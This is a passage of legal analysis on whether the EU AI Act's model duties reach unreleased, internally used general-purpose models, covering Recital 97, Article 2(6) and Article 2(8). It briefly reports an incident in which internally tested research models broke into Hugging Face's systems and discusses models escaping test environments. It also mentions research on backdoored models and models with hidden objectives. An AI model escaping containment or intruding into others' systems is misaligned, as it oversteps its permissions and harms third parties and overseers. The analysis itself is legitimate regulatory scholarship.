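A developer can therefore avoid the integration argument by keeping the agent out of its EU offices. In practice, it would probably have to block access there. A September briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems discuss the limits of relying on terms of use alone, and a rule in the staff handbook would presumably have similar limits.

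### Few duties for the system, many for the model

The Act imposes no requirements on most AI systems within its scope. When the European Commission prepared the original proposal, it estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements.

An in-house coding agent will usually count as an AI system put into service for the developer's own use. The Act bars the company from using it for a banned practice, such as inferring its employees' emotions, and the Commission considers the ban on harmful manipulation particularly relevant to agents. Transparency rules may apply where the agent deals with people. If the company uses it to choose between job applicants, it becomes a high-risk system with much heavier requirements. But if the agent only writes code and runs experiments, none of these rules requires the developer to test whether it could help with a cyberattack or to protect the model's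 parameters from theft.

Those duties apply to the model's provider, so a developer that only provides or deploys the agent doesn't have them. In practice, the developer's duties therefore depend mostly on Recital 97. If the deemed placing holds, the developer of the Dublin agent must meet all the obligations in Article 55. Otherwise, the Act still covers the agent but requires very little of the company.

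Treating the model as placed on the market would also make Article 53 apply, because the recital refers to the obligations for models in general. A US developer would have to appoint a representative in the EU before its Dublin engineers started using the agent. It would also have to publish a summary of the training content of a model it might never have announced. A court could take this as a sign that legislators weren't thinking of in-house models when they wrote these duties.

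## Recital 97 on purely internal use

The integration argument would cover almost any tool that a developer builds on its own model and gives to staff in the EU, even a trivial one. Recital 97 limits this by exempting some purely internal uses. The next sentence of the recital, however, seems to apply the model duties to models with systemic risk even when their use would otherwise be exempt.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* (the title is unofficial) exempts a model when its developer uses it for "purely internal processes", as long as these are "not essential" for providing others with a product or service and don't affect individuals' rights. However, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation" because of their potential for serious harm.

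If the exemption covers an unreleased frontier model, its developer may have no duties under Article 55, even though its Dublin engineers use the model every day. If the word "always" overrides the exemption, the developer has all the duties in that article. Neither the exemption nor the sentence containing "always" has a counterpart in the articles of the Act, and the Court of Justice limits the legal effect a recital can have by itself.

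### What the exemption requires

The model must be the developer's own. A bank that runs another company's model on its own servers doesn't need the exemption, because the bank isn't that model's provider.

The Act doesn't define "purely internal processes". In ordinary language, a process is internal when a company carries it out for itself. "Purely" probably rules out mixed cases, such as a tool that only employees use but that drafts replies for them to check and send to customers.

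It is less clear whether a process stays internal when something goes wrong. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. She starts from an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

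A Commission official has argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on Euronews. Experts doubt this because the Act generally excludes testing before release. The dispute isn't about Recital 97, but the official's reasoning would fit the recital's word "purely". A developer could answer that the exemption depends on what a company uses a model for, and that an accidental escape isn't a use.

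Read broadly, the condition on people's rights could exclude almost every internal use from the exemption. Almost every office tool handles names and email addresses, and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so merely processing someone's name might count as affecting that person's rights. The condition makes more sense if a process affects rights only when it can change how someone fares, for example by deciding who gets a job or by monitoring staff closely. A court could still decide that a smaller effect is enough.

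A developer has to meet all these conditions, and a single disqualifying use is probably enough to lose the exemption. The European Commission points out in its Q and A on general-purpose models that the model rules apply to the model itself, regardless of its ultimate use, so a developer can't owe the duties for only part of a model. One harmless internal use also can't free a model from duties that other uses have triggered. Otherwise the provider of a public chatbot could escape Chapter V by also using the same model for internal scheduling. The exemption must therefore mean that the company uses the model *only* for qualifying processes.

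The exemption is easy to lose because a general-purpose model has many uses. A company that uses its model to schedule meetings may be using it to rank job applicants a few months later.

### Three in-house tools

Suppose a developer builds three tools for its Dublin office. Each runs on a different general-purpose model, so the tools can be considered separately. The developer hasn't released any of the models, and all three are below the threshold for systemic risk.

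The exemption seems meant for uses like a **scheduling assistant** that finds free slots in people's calendars and books rooms. The company could sell its products just as well without it, and moving a meeting by an hour doesn't affect anyone's rights. The answer would change if the tool began to allocate shifts to hourly workers, since it would then influence what they earn.

The developer's recruiters use a **hiring tool** to rank job applicants. Only employees use it, and it probably isn't essential to any product. But the ranking affects who gets an interview, and a biased ranking can be unlawful discrimination. The exemption doesn't apply, so on the integration argument the developer has the Article 53 duties for the underlying model, in addition to the high-risk requirements that will apply to the tool.

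The **coding agent** writes training code, repairs data pipelines and runs experiments for the developer's next commercial model. Only the developer's engineers use it, and it makes no decisions about individuals. It might affect people's rights indirectly, through the training data it processes or the finished model, but counting those effects would be a very broad reading of the condition on rights. The exemption therefore depends on whether the agent's work is essential for providing a product to third parties.

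### When AI-written code is "essential"

One test of whether an internal process is essential to providing a product is whether the company could still provide the product if it stopped using the model. Another is whether the work itself is essential, whoever or whatever does it. The two tests often give different answers.

Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

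The figure is ambiguous evidence of dependence on the model. A company that gets four-fifths of its code from AI would struggle to write it all by hand, at least at the same pace. But Anthropic was already selling Claude when its engineers wrote nearly all the code themselves. It could argue that AI makes it faster, and that the extra speed isn't essential. A regulator would then have to estimate how the company would manage without its own tools, which is hard from outside.

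It is easier to ask whether the work is essential than whether the model's contribution to it is. The first question also fits the grammar of Recital 97 better, because "not essential" describes the processes for which a company uses the model. A company can't provide a software product without writing software, so on this reading the coding agent would serve an essential process even if it wrote only a tenth of the code.

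It is unclear how far this test extends. A firm that doesn't pay its staff or its electricity bill will soon have no product, so payroll and accounting could count as essential too. The exemption would then cover little more than minor tasks such as scheduling. A sensible limit would be to count only work whose results go into the product or keep it running, which would include production code but not payroll.

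Whether Google's use of AlphaEvolve counts as essential depends on the test. The agent made Google's data centres more efficient, but Google ran data centres before it had AlphaEvolve and could presumably do so again, so its use looks inessential if the test is whether Google could manage without it. The answer changes if the test is whether running data centres is essential to Google's services, which it obviously is.

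A developer could also argue that the coding agent isn't essential to "providing" a product, because it helps to develop a model that doesn't exist yet, and arguably nobody can provide a product before there is one. This argument has some force for early work, but it is much weaker if the agent also maintains the service customers use today, and the same agent will often do both jobs. Accepting the argument would also have the odd result that a developer could automate the entire creation of a commercial product and still call the process inessential to providing it.

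So the coding agent in this example probably serves an essential process. The case is less clear for an agent that explores new training methods, most of which will never reach a product. If it finds one that works, the company may use it in the next commercial model, but nobody knows at the outset whether that will happen. The case for exempting such research is stronger than for routine product engineering, although the research is closer to what worries researchers about internal deployment.

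Anthropic's figure isn't enough to classify any particular unreleased model. It is the company's own measurement, and it gives routine lines of code the same weight as difficult ones. It is also for Claude as a whole, so much of the code may come from models that Anthropic had already released, which the Act covers anyway. To apply the test to an unreleased model, the Commission would need to know what that model had worked on.

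### The Commission's changing account

The Commission's Q and A includes the sentence on systemic risk in its account of the exemption. In the version of December 2024, the European Commission states the integration rule and then makes an exception if three conditions are met:

- the provider uses the model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for a product or service to third parties;
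- the rights of natural persons are not affected;
- the model is not a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

A developer of a frontier model can never use the exemption, because it cannot meet the last condition. Even a scheduling assistant built on such a model would bring the model under Article 55 if the developer put the assistant into service in the Union. The Q and A still had this wording in March 2025, but it is uncertain whether the Commission's current version keeps it.

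Recital 97 exempts internal use that is not essential and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 instead list using a model for internal processes as one way of placing it on the market, if the use is essential or affects people's rights.

For the three tools above, the result is mostly the same, but the Commission's example differs from the recital in ways that could matter:

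- The example doesn't mention systemic risk. The guidelines quote Recital 97 several times when they discuss placing on the market, but never the sentence with "always".
- It counts only the rights of people in the Union. If recruiters in Dublin used the hiring tool solely to rank applicants in San Francisco, the recital would deny the exemption, but the Commission's example would not apply.
- It doesn't require the developer to build the model into a system. An overnight script that uses a bare model to write training data for a commercial product could therefore count, even if the script and the model together are not an AI system.

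The last difference would close the gap that Pistillo accepts for models outside any system. But the recital doesn't support it, because an exemption for some internal uses doesn't imply that every other internal use places a model on the market. The recital treats a model as placed on the market through its integration into a system, and the exemption only limits the consequences. To cover a model outside any system, the Commission needs support from Articles 3(9) and 3(10), which on their ordinary reading require a recipient.

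The list omits systemic risk, but it is only a set of examples, so the omission may not mean that the Commission changed its mind. If it did, an unreleased frontier model used only for scheduling would be outside Chapter V, because its use is neither essential nor harmful to anyone's rights. But a few paragraphs later, the guidelines repeat the recital's rule on integration without any exception for internal use. As it stands, that rule would cover a frontier model inside a scheduling assistant.

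The April 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ on the guidelines doesn't resolve the matter. It repeats the example of internal processes and again leaves out systemic risk. The safest conclusion is that the Commission once stated clearly that frontier models can't use the exemption, and that the guidelines and FAQ neither repeat nor contradict this. Relying on that omission would be risky for a developer, especially since the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the model duties.

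### Three readings of "always"

The simplest reading, which is also the one in the Commission's Q and A, is that "always" overrides the internal-use exemption for models with systemic risk. The order of the sentences supports this reading, because the exemption lifts the model duties "in any case" and the next sentence is that systemic-risk models should "always" have them. The reason given for this also applies to unreleased models, since a model can have seriously negative effects while only its developer uses it. As Pistillo notes, Recital 110 lists models training other models among the possible sources of systemic risk, and such training normally happens inside a company.

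Taken literally, though, "always" would cover even a half-trained model that nobody has used. That would conflict with the rest of Recital 97, under which the duties start only "once" a model is placed on the market, and the definition excludes models used solely for research before release. "Always" therefore needs some limit. Applying it only to the exemption in the previous sentence gives it a clear purpose without contradicting the rest of the recital.

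Others could read "always" as applying **only to models already on the market**, because the recital refers to the "relevant" duties and Article 55 gives duties only to providers. "Always" would still mean, for instance, that the provider of a released frontier model keeps its duties when it publishes the model under an open-source licence or builds it into a product. This reading fits the view in the IAPP guide that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

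This reading has two weaknesses. Recital 97 doesn't discuss open-source licences, whereas the sentence immediately before is about internal use. More importantly, the reading may not help the developer. Under the integration sentence, a model inside an in-house system counts as placed on the market once the developer puts the system into service. The exemption, as worded, lifts only the *obligations* for such a model, which still counts as placed on the market. If "always" applies to every model on the market, it applies to this one too.

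A developer would therefore have to argue that "on the market" here means actually supplied to an outsider, not merely treated as supplied. That argument is possible, but it gives the phrase two meanings within three sentences. The Commission's Q and A instead treats an exempt model as not placed on the market. That reading makes no difference to frontier models, because the Q and A excludes them from the exemption.

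A third position is that "always" has no legal effect, because no article repeats it. Articles 53 and 55 contain neither an exemption for internal use nor a rule denying it to models with systemic risk. A developer facing a fine would probably make this argument. It is a serious one, but it would also deny legal effect to the exemption the developer relies on, because that isn't in the articles either.

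The drafting history might help to choose between these readings. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states settled the present rules in negotiations that ended in December 2023. The shift from "in any case not" to "always" looks like a compromise, though that is a guess from the wording alone. Successive drafts would be better evidence. If negotiators added "always" after the exemption was already there, they most likely meant to restrict the exemption. Drafts could support such a reading, but they couldn't add a rule that is missing from the final articles.

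On the text alone, the Commission's original reading is the best of the three. It explains the sentence's placement and doesn't imply that the drafters wrote a sentence with almost no purpose. This doesn't settle whether a court would give the sentence any effect.

### What a recital can do

The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but it doesn't treat them as rules. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), as Pistillo quotes it, the Court accepted that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule" but said it can't itself be such a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that a preamble has no binding force and can't justify departing from the act's provisions. *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005) also ruled out using a preamble to interpret provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

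These cases are about agriculture, but the rule is general and still current. Pistillo cites the 2026 judgment *Secab* in the same line of cases. He uses *Casa Fleischhandels* to support the integration sentence in Recital 97, and the stricter cases to reject a broad reading of Recital 109 on scientific research. The stricter cases are just as relevant to the internal-use exemption.

If an in-house model has been placed on the market within the meaning of Article 3(9), its developer is a provider, and Article 53 applies without any exception for internal use. The legislators wrote exceptions into that article for open-source models and could have written one for internal use. An exemption found only in a recital would remove duties that the article imposes, which *Nilsson* forbids. If the model has not been placed on the market, Article 53 imposes no duties and the exemption is unnecessary.

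The exemption could still hold if the recital is read as explaining Article 3(10), which requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Perhaps internal work that neither contributes to a product nor affects anyone's rights is too remote from commerce to count as commercial activity. The recital would then clarify the article instead of departing from it. But the Commission's Blue Guide interprets commercial activity as anything in a business-related context, which includes a company booking meeting rooms.

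"Always" has a somewhat stronger legal basis if it only restricts the exemption. It then takes nothing away from the articles, and a systemic-risk model keeps the duties that Articles 53 and 55 already impose on a model on the market. If the sentence instead had to bring in a model that the articles don't cover, it would be creating a rule, which a recital cannot do under *Casa Fleischhandels*.

The result therefore depends on how many of the recital's sentences a court follows. The table assumes that the developer has built its model into a system and put that system into service for its staff in the Union, that nobody outside the company has access, and that "supply" requires an outside recipient.

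| Sentences of Recital 97 that the court follows | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, internal-use exemption and "always" | Duties apply unless the use is purely internal, inessential and leaves rights unaffected | Duties apply whatever the use |
| Integration and internal-use exemption | Duties apply unless the use is purely internal, inessential and leaves rights unaffected | Same as for an ordinary model |
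| Integration only | Duties apply whatever the use | Duties apply whatever the use |
| None | No duties | No duties |

Rejecting the "always" sentence changes the outcome only if the court still accepts the exemption that the sentence restricts. That would be a strange choice, since the exemption is harder to reconcile with the articles. If the court rejected both sentences, the developer of a frontier model would gain nothing, because it would have duties for every internal use unless the court also rejected the integration sentence.

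For the coding agent, "always" may not matter. If building the next commercial model is an essential process, the exemption doesn't cover even an ordinary model used that way. The word matters for a frontier model that a company uses only for exploratory research or office work. To fine the developer of such a model, the Commission would have to rely on the integration sentence to show that the developer had placed it on the market. It would also have to rely on "always" to deny the developer the exemption, unless the court disregarded the exemption altogether. Two sentences of a recital may be too weak a basis for a fine.

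## The scientific research exemption in Article 2(6)

Article 2(6), which is part of the binding text, exempts some AI systems and AI models, "including their output", from the whole Act. In Mishcon de Reya's reproduction, they must be "specifically developed" for scientific research and development, and that must also be the "sole purpose" for which the developer puts them into service. Recital 97's exemption for internal use lifts only the duties for models, and a court might give it no effect because no article repeats it.

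If an unreleased frontier model met these conditions, its developer would have no obligations under Article 55, even if it built the model into a system for its engineers in Dublin. The word "always" in Recital 97 wouldn't change this, because a recital can't override an article.

The exemption in Article 2(6) is worded narrowly. It probably covers small models that researchers build for an experiment, and almost no frontier models. A broader reading would exempt many in-house models, because AI companies call much of their work research. The main uncertainty is the meaning of "scientific", which the Act doesn't define.

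### What the developer has to show

The exemption covers a system or model only if its developer created it specifically for scientific research, put it into service for that purpose, and has no other purpose for it.

Pistillo reads "specifically developed" as covering only models and systems that a developer builds ad hoc for research. On this reading, a general assistant doesn't qualify if the company that trained it later gives a copy to its biologists, even if they use it only for science. Research must also be the model's "sole" purpose, so a model that analyses experiments and also drafts contracts stays under the Act. According to Recital 25, any other AI system that "may be used" for research and development remains subject to the rules.

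Only systems can be put into service, so if that condition were read literally, no model could qualify for the exemption and the words "or AI models" would have no effect. The drafters presumably meant the condition to cover a model that its developer has started to use, whether alone or inside a system.

A developer's purpose can also change between training and use. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, work through the four possible combinations:

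| Purpose during development | Purpose when put into service | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Only scientific research | Only scientific research | Yes |
| Only scientific research | Something else | No |
| Something else | Only scientific research | Unclear |
| Something else | Something else | No |

The unclear case matters for frontier models because a developer may train a model for release, decide it is too dangerous to sell, and keep it for research. Meszaros and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which developers build a system to screen patients, then change their minds and use it only to study medical images. Under the exemption's wording, the system does not qualify, but they find that result illogical.

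The view that the Act still covers a model after its developer cancels the release is easier to defend for a frontier model. Cancelling the release does not change the model's capabilities, and if a change of plan were enough to end coverage, a developer could avoid the Act by announcing one.

The opposite change also happens, when a research model turns out to be worth selling. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the model loses the exemption retroactively, and Article 2(6) contains no rule on this. Most likely the exemption ends when the developer sells the model or gives it another purpose, and the earlier period stays exempt unless the company had a product in mind all along. Such an intention is hard to prove, and an honest researcher may not know at the start whether the work has commercial value. A regulator would probably have to rely on budgets and internal plans from the time of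 training.

Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, doubt that Article 2(6) covers general-purpose models. The article refers to "AI models" without adding "general-purpose", and the Act has separate research provisions for general-purpose models in Article 3(63) and Recital 109. If they are right, no developer can use Article 2(6) to avoid Chapter V. But the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of "AI model", so a paragraph about AI models would need clearer wording to exclude it. Pistillo assumes that the exemption can apply.

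Even so, few general-purpose models will meet the exemption's conditions, because developers usually pay for a model's breadth in order to use it. A broadly capable model can still have a purely scientific purpose. A university, for example, could train one only to study how such models learn. A company that sells AI products would have more trouble showing that it paid for a frontier training run solely for science.

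### Output

The words "including their output" extend the exemption to whatever the system or model produces. Without them, Article 2(1)(c) could make an exempt system subject to the Act whenever people in the Union used its output. A Californian laboratory that builds a model solely to simulate living cells can therefore send the model's results to colleagues in Dublin without becoming subject to the Act.

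The phrase "including their output" is harder to apply when the output is another AI model. If an exempt research model designs a successor, the successor generally shouldn't be exempt merely because it is output. It is itself an AI model, so the developer would have to show that it too exists solely for scientific research. Otherwise, a developer could use one exempt model to produce any number of exempt commercial models.

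Code and experimental results raise a milder version of the same problem. They are output in the ordinary sense, and a company may put them straight into a product. But if the company planned to do so from the start, the model that produced them never had a purely scientific purpose, so the exemption does not apply.

### How the exemption entered the Act

The Commission did not examine the Act's impact on academic research when it prepared the proposal, according to Wernick and Meding. Critics, including Smuha and colleagues in 2021, complained that the early drafts contained no research exemption. The legislators added one during the negotiations.

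A draft of Article 2 on a site run by Algolia, a search-software company, has the exemption in nearly its final form as paragraph 5a. One difference is that the draft refers to "AI systems and models", where the final text has "AI systems or AI models". Paragraph 5b contains the exclusion for research and testing that became Article 2(8).

This history suggests that the legislators wanted to protect the freedom of science, which is also a subject of Recital 25, and were not thinking of AI companies' internal research. The history is not conclusive, because nothing in the final wording limits the exemption to universities or public bodies. According to Meszaros and colleagues, whether an organisation is public or private may be an indication, but the decisive question is whether it uses the system exclusively for scientific research.

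### Scientific and product-oriented research

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented research, testing and development". Article 2(8) exempts both kinds of work until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. After that, a laboratory can still use a system it built solely for scientific research without coming under the Act, but a company comes under the Act as soon as it puts a system into service for product-oriented research.

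This limits how broadly a developer can read "and development" in the phrase "scientific research and development". Read alone, those words might cover any technical development that involves some science, which would include nearly all of an AI company's work. But under that reading, there would be little reason for Recital 25 to treat product-oriented work separately.

The recital doesn't explain how to tell the two apart. As published on the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act, it adds that all research and development should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research". Wernick and Meding point out that this is not binding. If a model qualifies for the exemption, its developer is free of the Act's evaluation and security duties for that model, and nothing else in the Act replaces them, although other EU law still applies.

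Recital 109 is looser. Under it, people who "develop or use" models for scientific research purposes need not comply with the duties of providers of general-purpose models. It omits the word "sole", and because of the "or", it seems enough to use a model for research even if it was developed for another reason. That would decide the unclear case in the table above in the developer's favour. A company that shelved a commercial release and gave the model to its scientists could claim the exemption.

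Pistillo rejects this reading because it would depart from Article 2(6), which requires both development and use for research. The Court of Justice does not allow a recital to depart from an article in this way. Wernick and Meding, by contrast, read Recital 109 as confirming that general-purpose models have their own research exemption, though they paraphrase the exemption as applying to people who develop *and* use models for science.

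Recital 109 introduces the exclusion with the principle that duties should be proportionate to "the type of model provider", so it may be meant more for individual scientists and small research groups than for the largest developers. Either way, the recital can't exempt a frontier developer that Article 2(6) does not exempt.

### The comparison with chemicals law

To work out what "scientific" means, Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes the same distinction. REACH separates scientific research and development from "product and process orientated" research and development, and exempts the scientific kind from some of its obligations.

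Under REACH, scientific research and development means experiments, analysis or research "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance gives laboratory experiments and in vitro diagnostics as examples. Conditions are controlled if there are measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as letting only qualified staff handle the substance.

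Product-oriented research is any scientific development related to "product development or the further development of a substance". The agency's examples include scaling up or improving a production process, in a pilot plant or in full production.

Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, scale and purpose. Under the scale criterion, scientific AI research would take place in controlled conditions and at laboratory scale. Under the purpose criterion, research would be scientific if it is not product-oriented, and work aimed at improving or scaling AI capabilities, products or the training process would count as product-oriented.

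The results for four kinds of model are fairly clear:

- **A small model for interpretability research.** Researchers in this field try to work out how a neural network computes its answers. OpenAI trained models with an architecture similar to GPT-2, by now a very old design, and forced most of their weights to zero so that the internal computations would be easier to untangle. Such a model is small and has no direct use in a product, so it meets both criteria.
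- **A model with a deliberate fault.** Researchers call these "model organisms", after the mice and flies of biology. In one experiment they trained backdoors into models (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) and tested whether safety training removed them. In another they gave a model a hidden objective and audited it. Pistillo counts this as scientific research too.
- **An agent that improves processor use.** If an agent finds ways to get more work out of a developer's chips, it improves the process by which the company makes its models. That is close to the chemical agency's example of a better production process, and Pistillo classes it as product-oriented. Google's AlphaEvolve does work of this kind.
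- **A frontier model that designs its successor.** This fails both criteria. The work is far beyond laboratory scale and aims at a more capable model. It might not help if the successor also stays in-house, because REACH counts "further development" of a substance as product-oriented even without a new product.

Researchers often make a model with a deliberate fault by further training an existing model, so they have developed only the altered copy for research. If the original is the developer's unreleased frontier model, the copy's exemption doesn't cover it.

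The exemption is therefore easiest to claim for models whose developers need it least. A model the size of GPT-2 is far below the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would have no Article 55 duties even without the exemption. The developers of the agent and the successor-designing model would benefit from the exemption, but it doesn't cover those models.

Pistillo offers REACH only as an initial point of reference and leaves open how far REACH's definitions should guide the AI Act. REACH regulates physical substances, and its limit in tonnes has no obvious counterpart in computing. The legislators put no number into Article 2(6), though the Act's compute threshold might seem a natural substitute for tonnage because it would exclude every model presumed to have systemic risk from the exemption.

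The idea of controlled conditions applies better. Pistillo suggests that it may explain why the law regulates scientific research more lightly, since an accident in a well-controlled experiment does less damage. An agent with internet access and permission to change the company's code is not working in controlled conditions in this sense. Describing a model as a research model does not establish that its conditions are controlled, either. OpenAI's "internal-only research model" played a part in the Hugging Face break-in.

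### Large science and private science

Research can be very large without being product-oriented. One of Pistillo's own counter-examples is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The paper in which one of its teams announced the discovery of the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors.

AI can also contribute to large scientific projects, and the EU has a treaty objective of strengthening its scientific base. It would be strange if the exemption covered a laboratory's toy model but not a large model that a public institute trained solely to study disease.

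This objection is convincing, and scale shouldn't be a condition of the exemption, but it can still be evidence of the developer's purpose. Few organisations can afford a frontier training run without expecting to earn the money back, so a very large run by a commercial developer makes a purely scientific purpose less believable.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is another possible model, and it doesn't mention scale. Its Recital 159 gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes "technological development and demonstration", applied research and privately funded research. The legal scholar Michèle Finck makes this comparison in a 2025 article on the AI Act's "lost research exemption", which Pistillo cites. Under the GDPR's definition, much of the work inside an AI company would count as scientific research.

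The comparison helps a developer by showing that privately funded research can still be scientific. But it shouldn't be read to mean that all technological development and applied research is scientific, because that would leave hardly any product-oriented research for Recital 25 to distinguish.

The two laws also differ in how much they exempt. Research under the GDPR is excused from particular rules but remains subject to the regulation, whereas Article 2(6) lifts the whole AI Act from the research it covers, including the bans on certain practices. Wernick and Meding favour reading the exemption narrowly for banned systems, because the Act gives such weight to health, safety and fundamental rights. More generally, the greater an exemption's effect, the less reason there is to borrow a broad definition from a law where the effect is smaller.

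If scale is not a criterion, however, the exemption depends on purpose, which is often unclear. Pistillo gives the example of a model that devises and tests a new method of learning, which its developer later adopts for the next generation of products. Van Eecke and Regenhardt likewise write in their 2024 commentary that a project may have both scientific and practical applications, and that this casts doubt on whether the exemption applies. Meszaros and colleagues add that some public funders require scientists to work with companies, even on projects with no foreseeable application.

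If any later use in a product ended the exemption, almost no useful science would qualify. A better test is the developer's purpose when it built and used the model. A university group that studies how networks generalise is doing science even if a company later reads the paper. It is harder to believe that a frontier developer is not aiming at a product, because the people who run its experiments may work next to those who train its next product, and they routinely share results.

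Finck considers the exemption precarious in practice, and Wernick and Meding agree. All three ask the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also mentions requests for clearer guidance on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. Guidance for medical researchers would help hospitals, but it might not settle whether AI experiments run by a language model count as science.

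### Models that automate AI research

A developer that builds a model to automate AI research can argue that this work is scientific research in the ordinary sense of the term. Machine learning is an academic subject with its own conferences, where company researchers publish alongside professors. According to Wernick and Meding, some commentators accept that the work of a corporate unit such as Google Health could fall under the scientific exemption in certain circumstances. If studying how neural networks learn is science when people do it, it seems arbitrary to say that the same experiments are not science when a model runs them.

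Pistillo raises the opposite possibility in a footnote, that "scientific research and development" might cover only scientific projects in a broader sense and not AI research. A model for AI researchers could then never be exempt, even though a model for biologists could be. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 25, which refers to scientific research and development "on AI systems or models". AI research can evidently be scientific, so whether the exemption applies depends on what the particular model is for.

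The exemption probably doesn't cover a typical automated researcher at a frontier company. The company builds it to make the next model better or cheaper, which is a product-oriented purpose even if some of the experiments would interest a scientist. Scientific research must also be the "sole" purpose, so an agent that runs thousands of experiments would lose the exemption if the company also used it for a single product. The company would have to keep the agent away from ordinary engineering for as long as it wanted the exemption.

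The purpose of Chapter V also offers an argument for reading the exemption narrowly. The Code of Practice lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It would be odd if a developer had to assess that capability in a model it sells as an assistant but could ignore it in a model built only to automate AI research. This argument can't override clear wording in Article 2(6), but the word "scientific" isn't clear, and a court is entitled to prefer the meaning that makes the Act more coherent.

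A more limited automated researcher could qualify for the exemption. For example, a company might train a model only to study how other models deceive their users, keep it in a closed environment and publish the findings. The company's interest in safer products would be a background motive, much like a drug company's commercial interest when it funds basic biology. Regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that is too close to product development.

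The hardest case is a company with no products that trains a series of models, each to help design the next. It could describe its work as a scientific study of intelligence. Its investors presumably expect a product eventually, and under the REACH comparison, work on greater capabilities would count as product-oriented in any case. But if the company had no commercial plan, the argument against exempting it would be weaker than for a developer already selling its current models.

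### Release and sharing

Public release probably ends the exemption. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued this in a 2023 paper on regulating ChatGPT, when the Act was still a draft. In the passage Pistillo quotes, they reason that a public release is unlikely to have scientific research as its "sole purpose", because anyone may then use the system for anything.

Wernick and Meding reach the same result from the final text, but for a different reason. Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, and the exemption doesn't cover that act even if the uploader's motives are scientific.

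Meszaros and colleagues read the exemption more leniently and apply it to a system placed on the market solely for research. The text weighs against this reading. Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service, so the omission of placing on the market from Article 2(6) looks deliberate.

A developer can share a research system to a limited extent. Wernick and Meding accept that the exemption covers direct use by a research collaborator. A company could therefore give a university laboratory a system built for their joint experiments. Offering the same system to every laboratory that asked would be closer to placing it on the market.

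This awkwardly favors closed research over open research. A university group may lose the exemption if it publishes its model alongside a paper, as the major machine learning conferences encourage. A company that runs the same experiment without releasing the model keeps the exemption, but only if its purpose really is scientific, so the difference benefits small in-house experiments more than frontier models.

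### A general-purpose model inside a research system

A developer might build a system solely to help its biologists interpret experiments, and run it on an unreleased general-purpose model. The system then meets the conditions of Article 2(6), but the model doesn't, because the developer trained it for wider use.

Pistillo calls this an open question. He suggests that the "or" in "AI systems or AI models" allows a separate answer for each, so the system could be exempt even if the model is not. He notes that the chapter on Article 2 in the same work, the Cambridge Commentary, takes a different view. The commentary aims to map competing readings rather than advocate one throughout, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

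The word "or" is weak evidence by itself. The draft on Algolia's site had "and" there, and the change may have been only editorial. Still, it makes sense to decide separately whether a system and its model are exempt, because the Act sets different duties for each. A company shouldn't be able to exempt a frontier model by building one scientific tool on it, though the tool itself could still be exempt.

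However, separate answers leave a gap. The integration argument depends on the developer putting the surrounding system into service. If the Act doesn't apply to the research system, the developer can argue that putting it into service has no legal effect and so doesn't place the model on the market. The model would then fall outside the Act without meeting the conditions of Article 2(6).

The Commission could answer that Article 2(6) exempts the system from the rules, but that the developer has still put it into service. The duties in Article 55 apply to the model, which isn't exempt. Without this reading, a developer could train any frontier model and use it only through research tools, which would make the words "specifically developed" meaningless. But the reading stretches the integration sentence of Recital 97, which is already open to challenge, to cover a system that Article 2(6)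 expressly excludes from the Act, so a court could reasonably reject it.

The gap exists only while the model is used solely in research systems. If the developer also builds the model into a coding agent for its product engineers in Dublin, that agent is not exempt, and the integration argument applies to the model through the agent.

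## Work before release: Article 2(8) and duties during development

Few frontier models can meet the conditions of the scientific research exclusion, but developers of unreleased models can also use Article 2(8), which covers commercial as well as scientific research. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, according to the text on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. This work must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions".

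If a developer sells its model, the exclusion ends on a date that is usually easy to find. A model that is never sold has no such date, so its developer could claim that the exclusion lasts as long as the model exists. That claim fails if the developer has already put a system built on the model into service and a court accepts the integration argument. The claim is also in tension with several Chapter V duties that seem to start while a model is still in training, when Article 2(8) appears to exclude the whole Act.

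### Work on a model and work by a model

Article 2(8) exempts the work that people do on a model, such as training and testing it. It doesn't exempt the use of a deployed model to produce research. Pistillo draws this distinction because the paragraph is about activity that comes before deployment.

Suppose a developer's engineers already rely on model A and have it run training experiments for an unfinished model B. The experiments are development activity regarding B, so the Act doesn't apply to them as far as B is concerned, but they are also a use of A. If the developer has put an agent built on A into service in Dublin, the Article 2(8) exemption no longer covers that agent or, on the integration argument, A.

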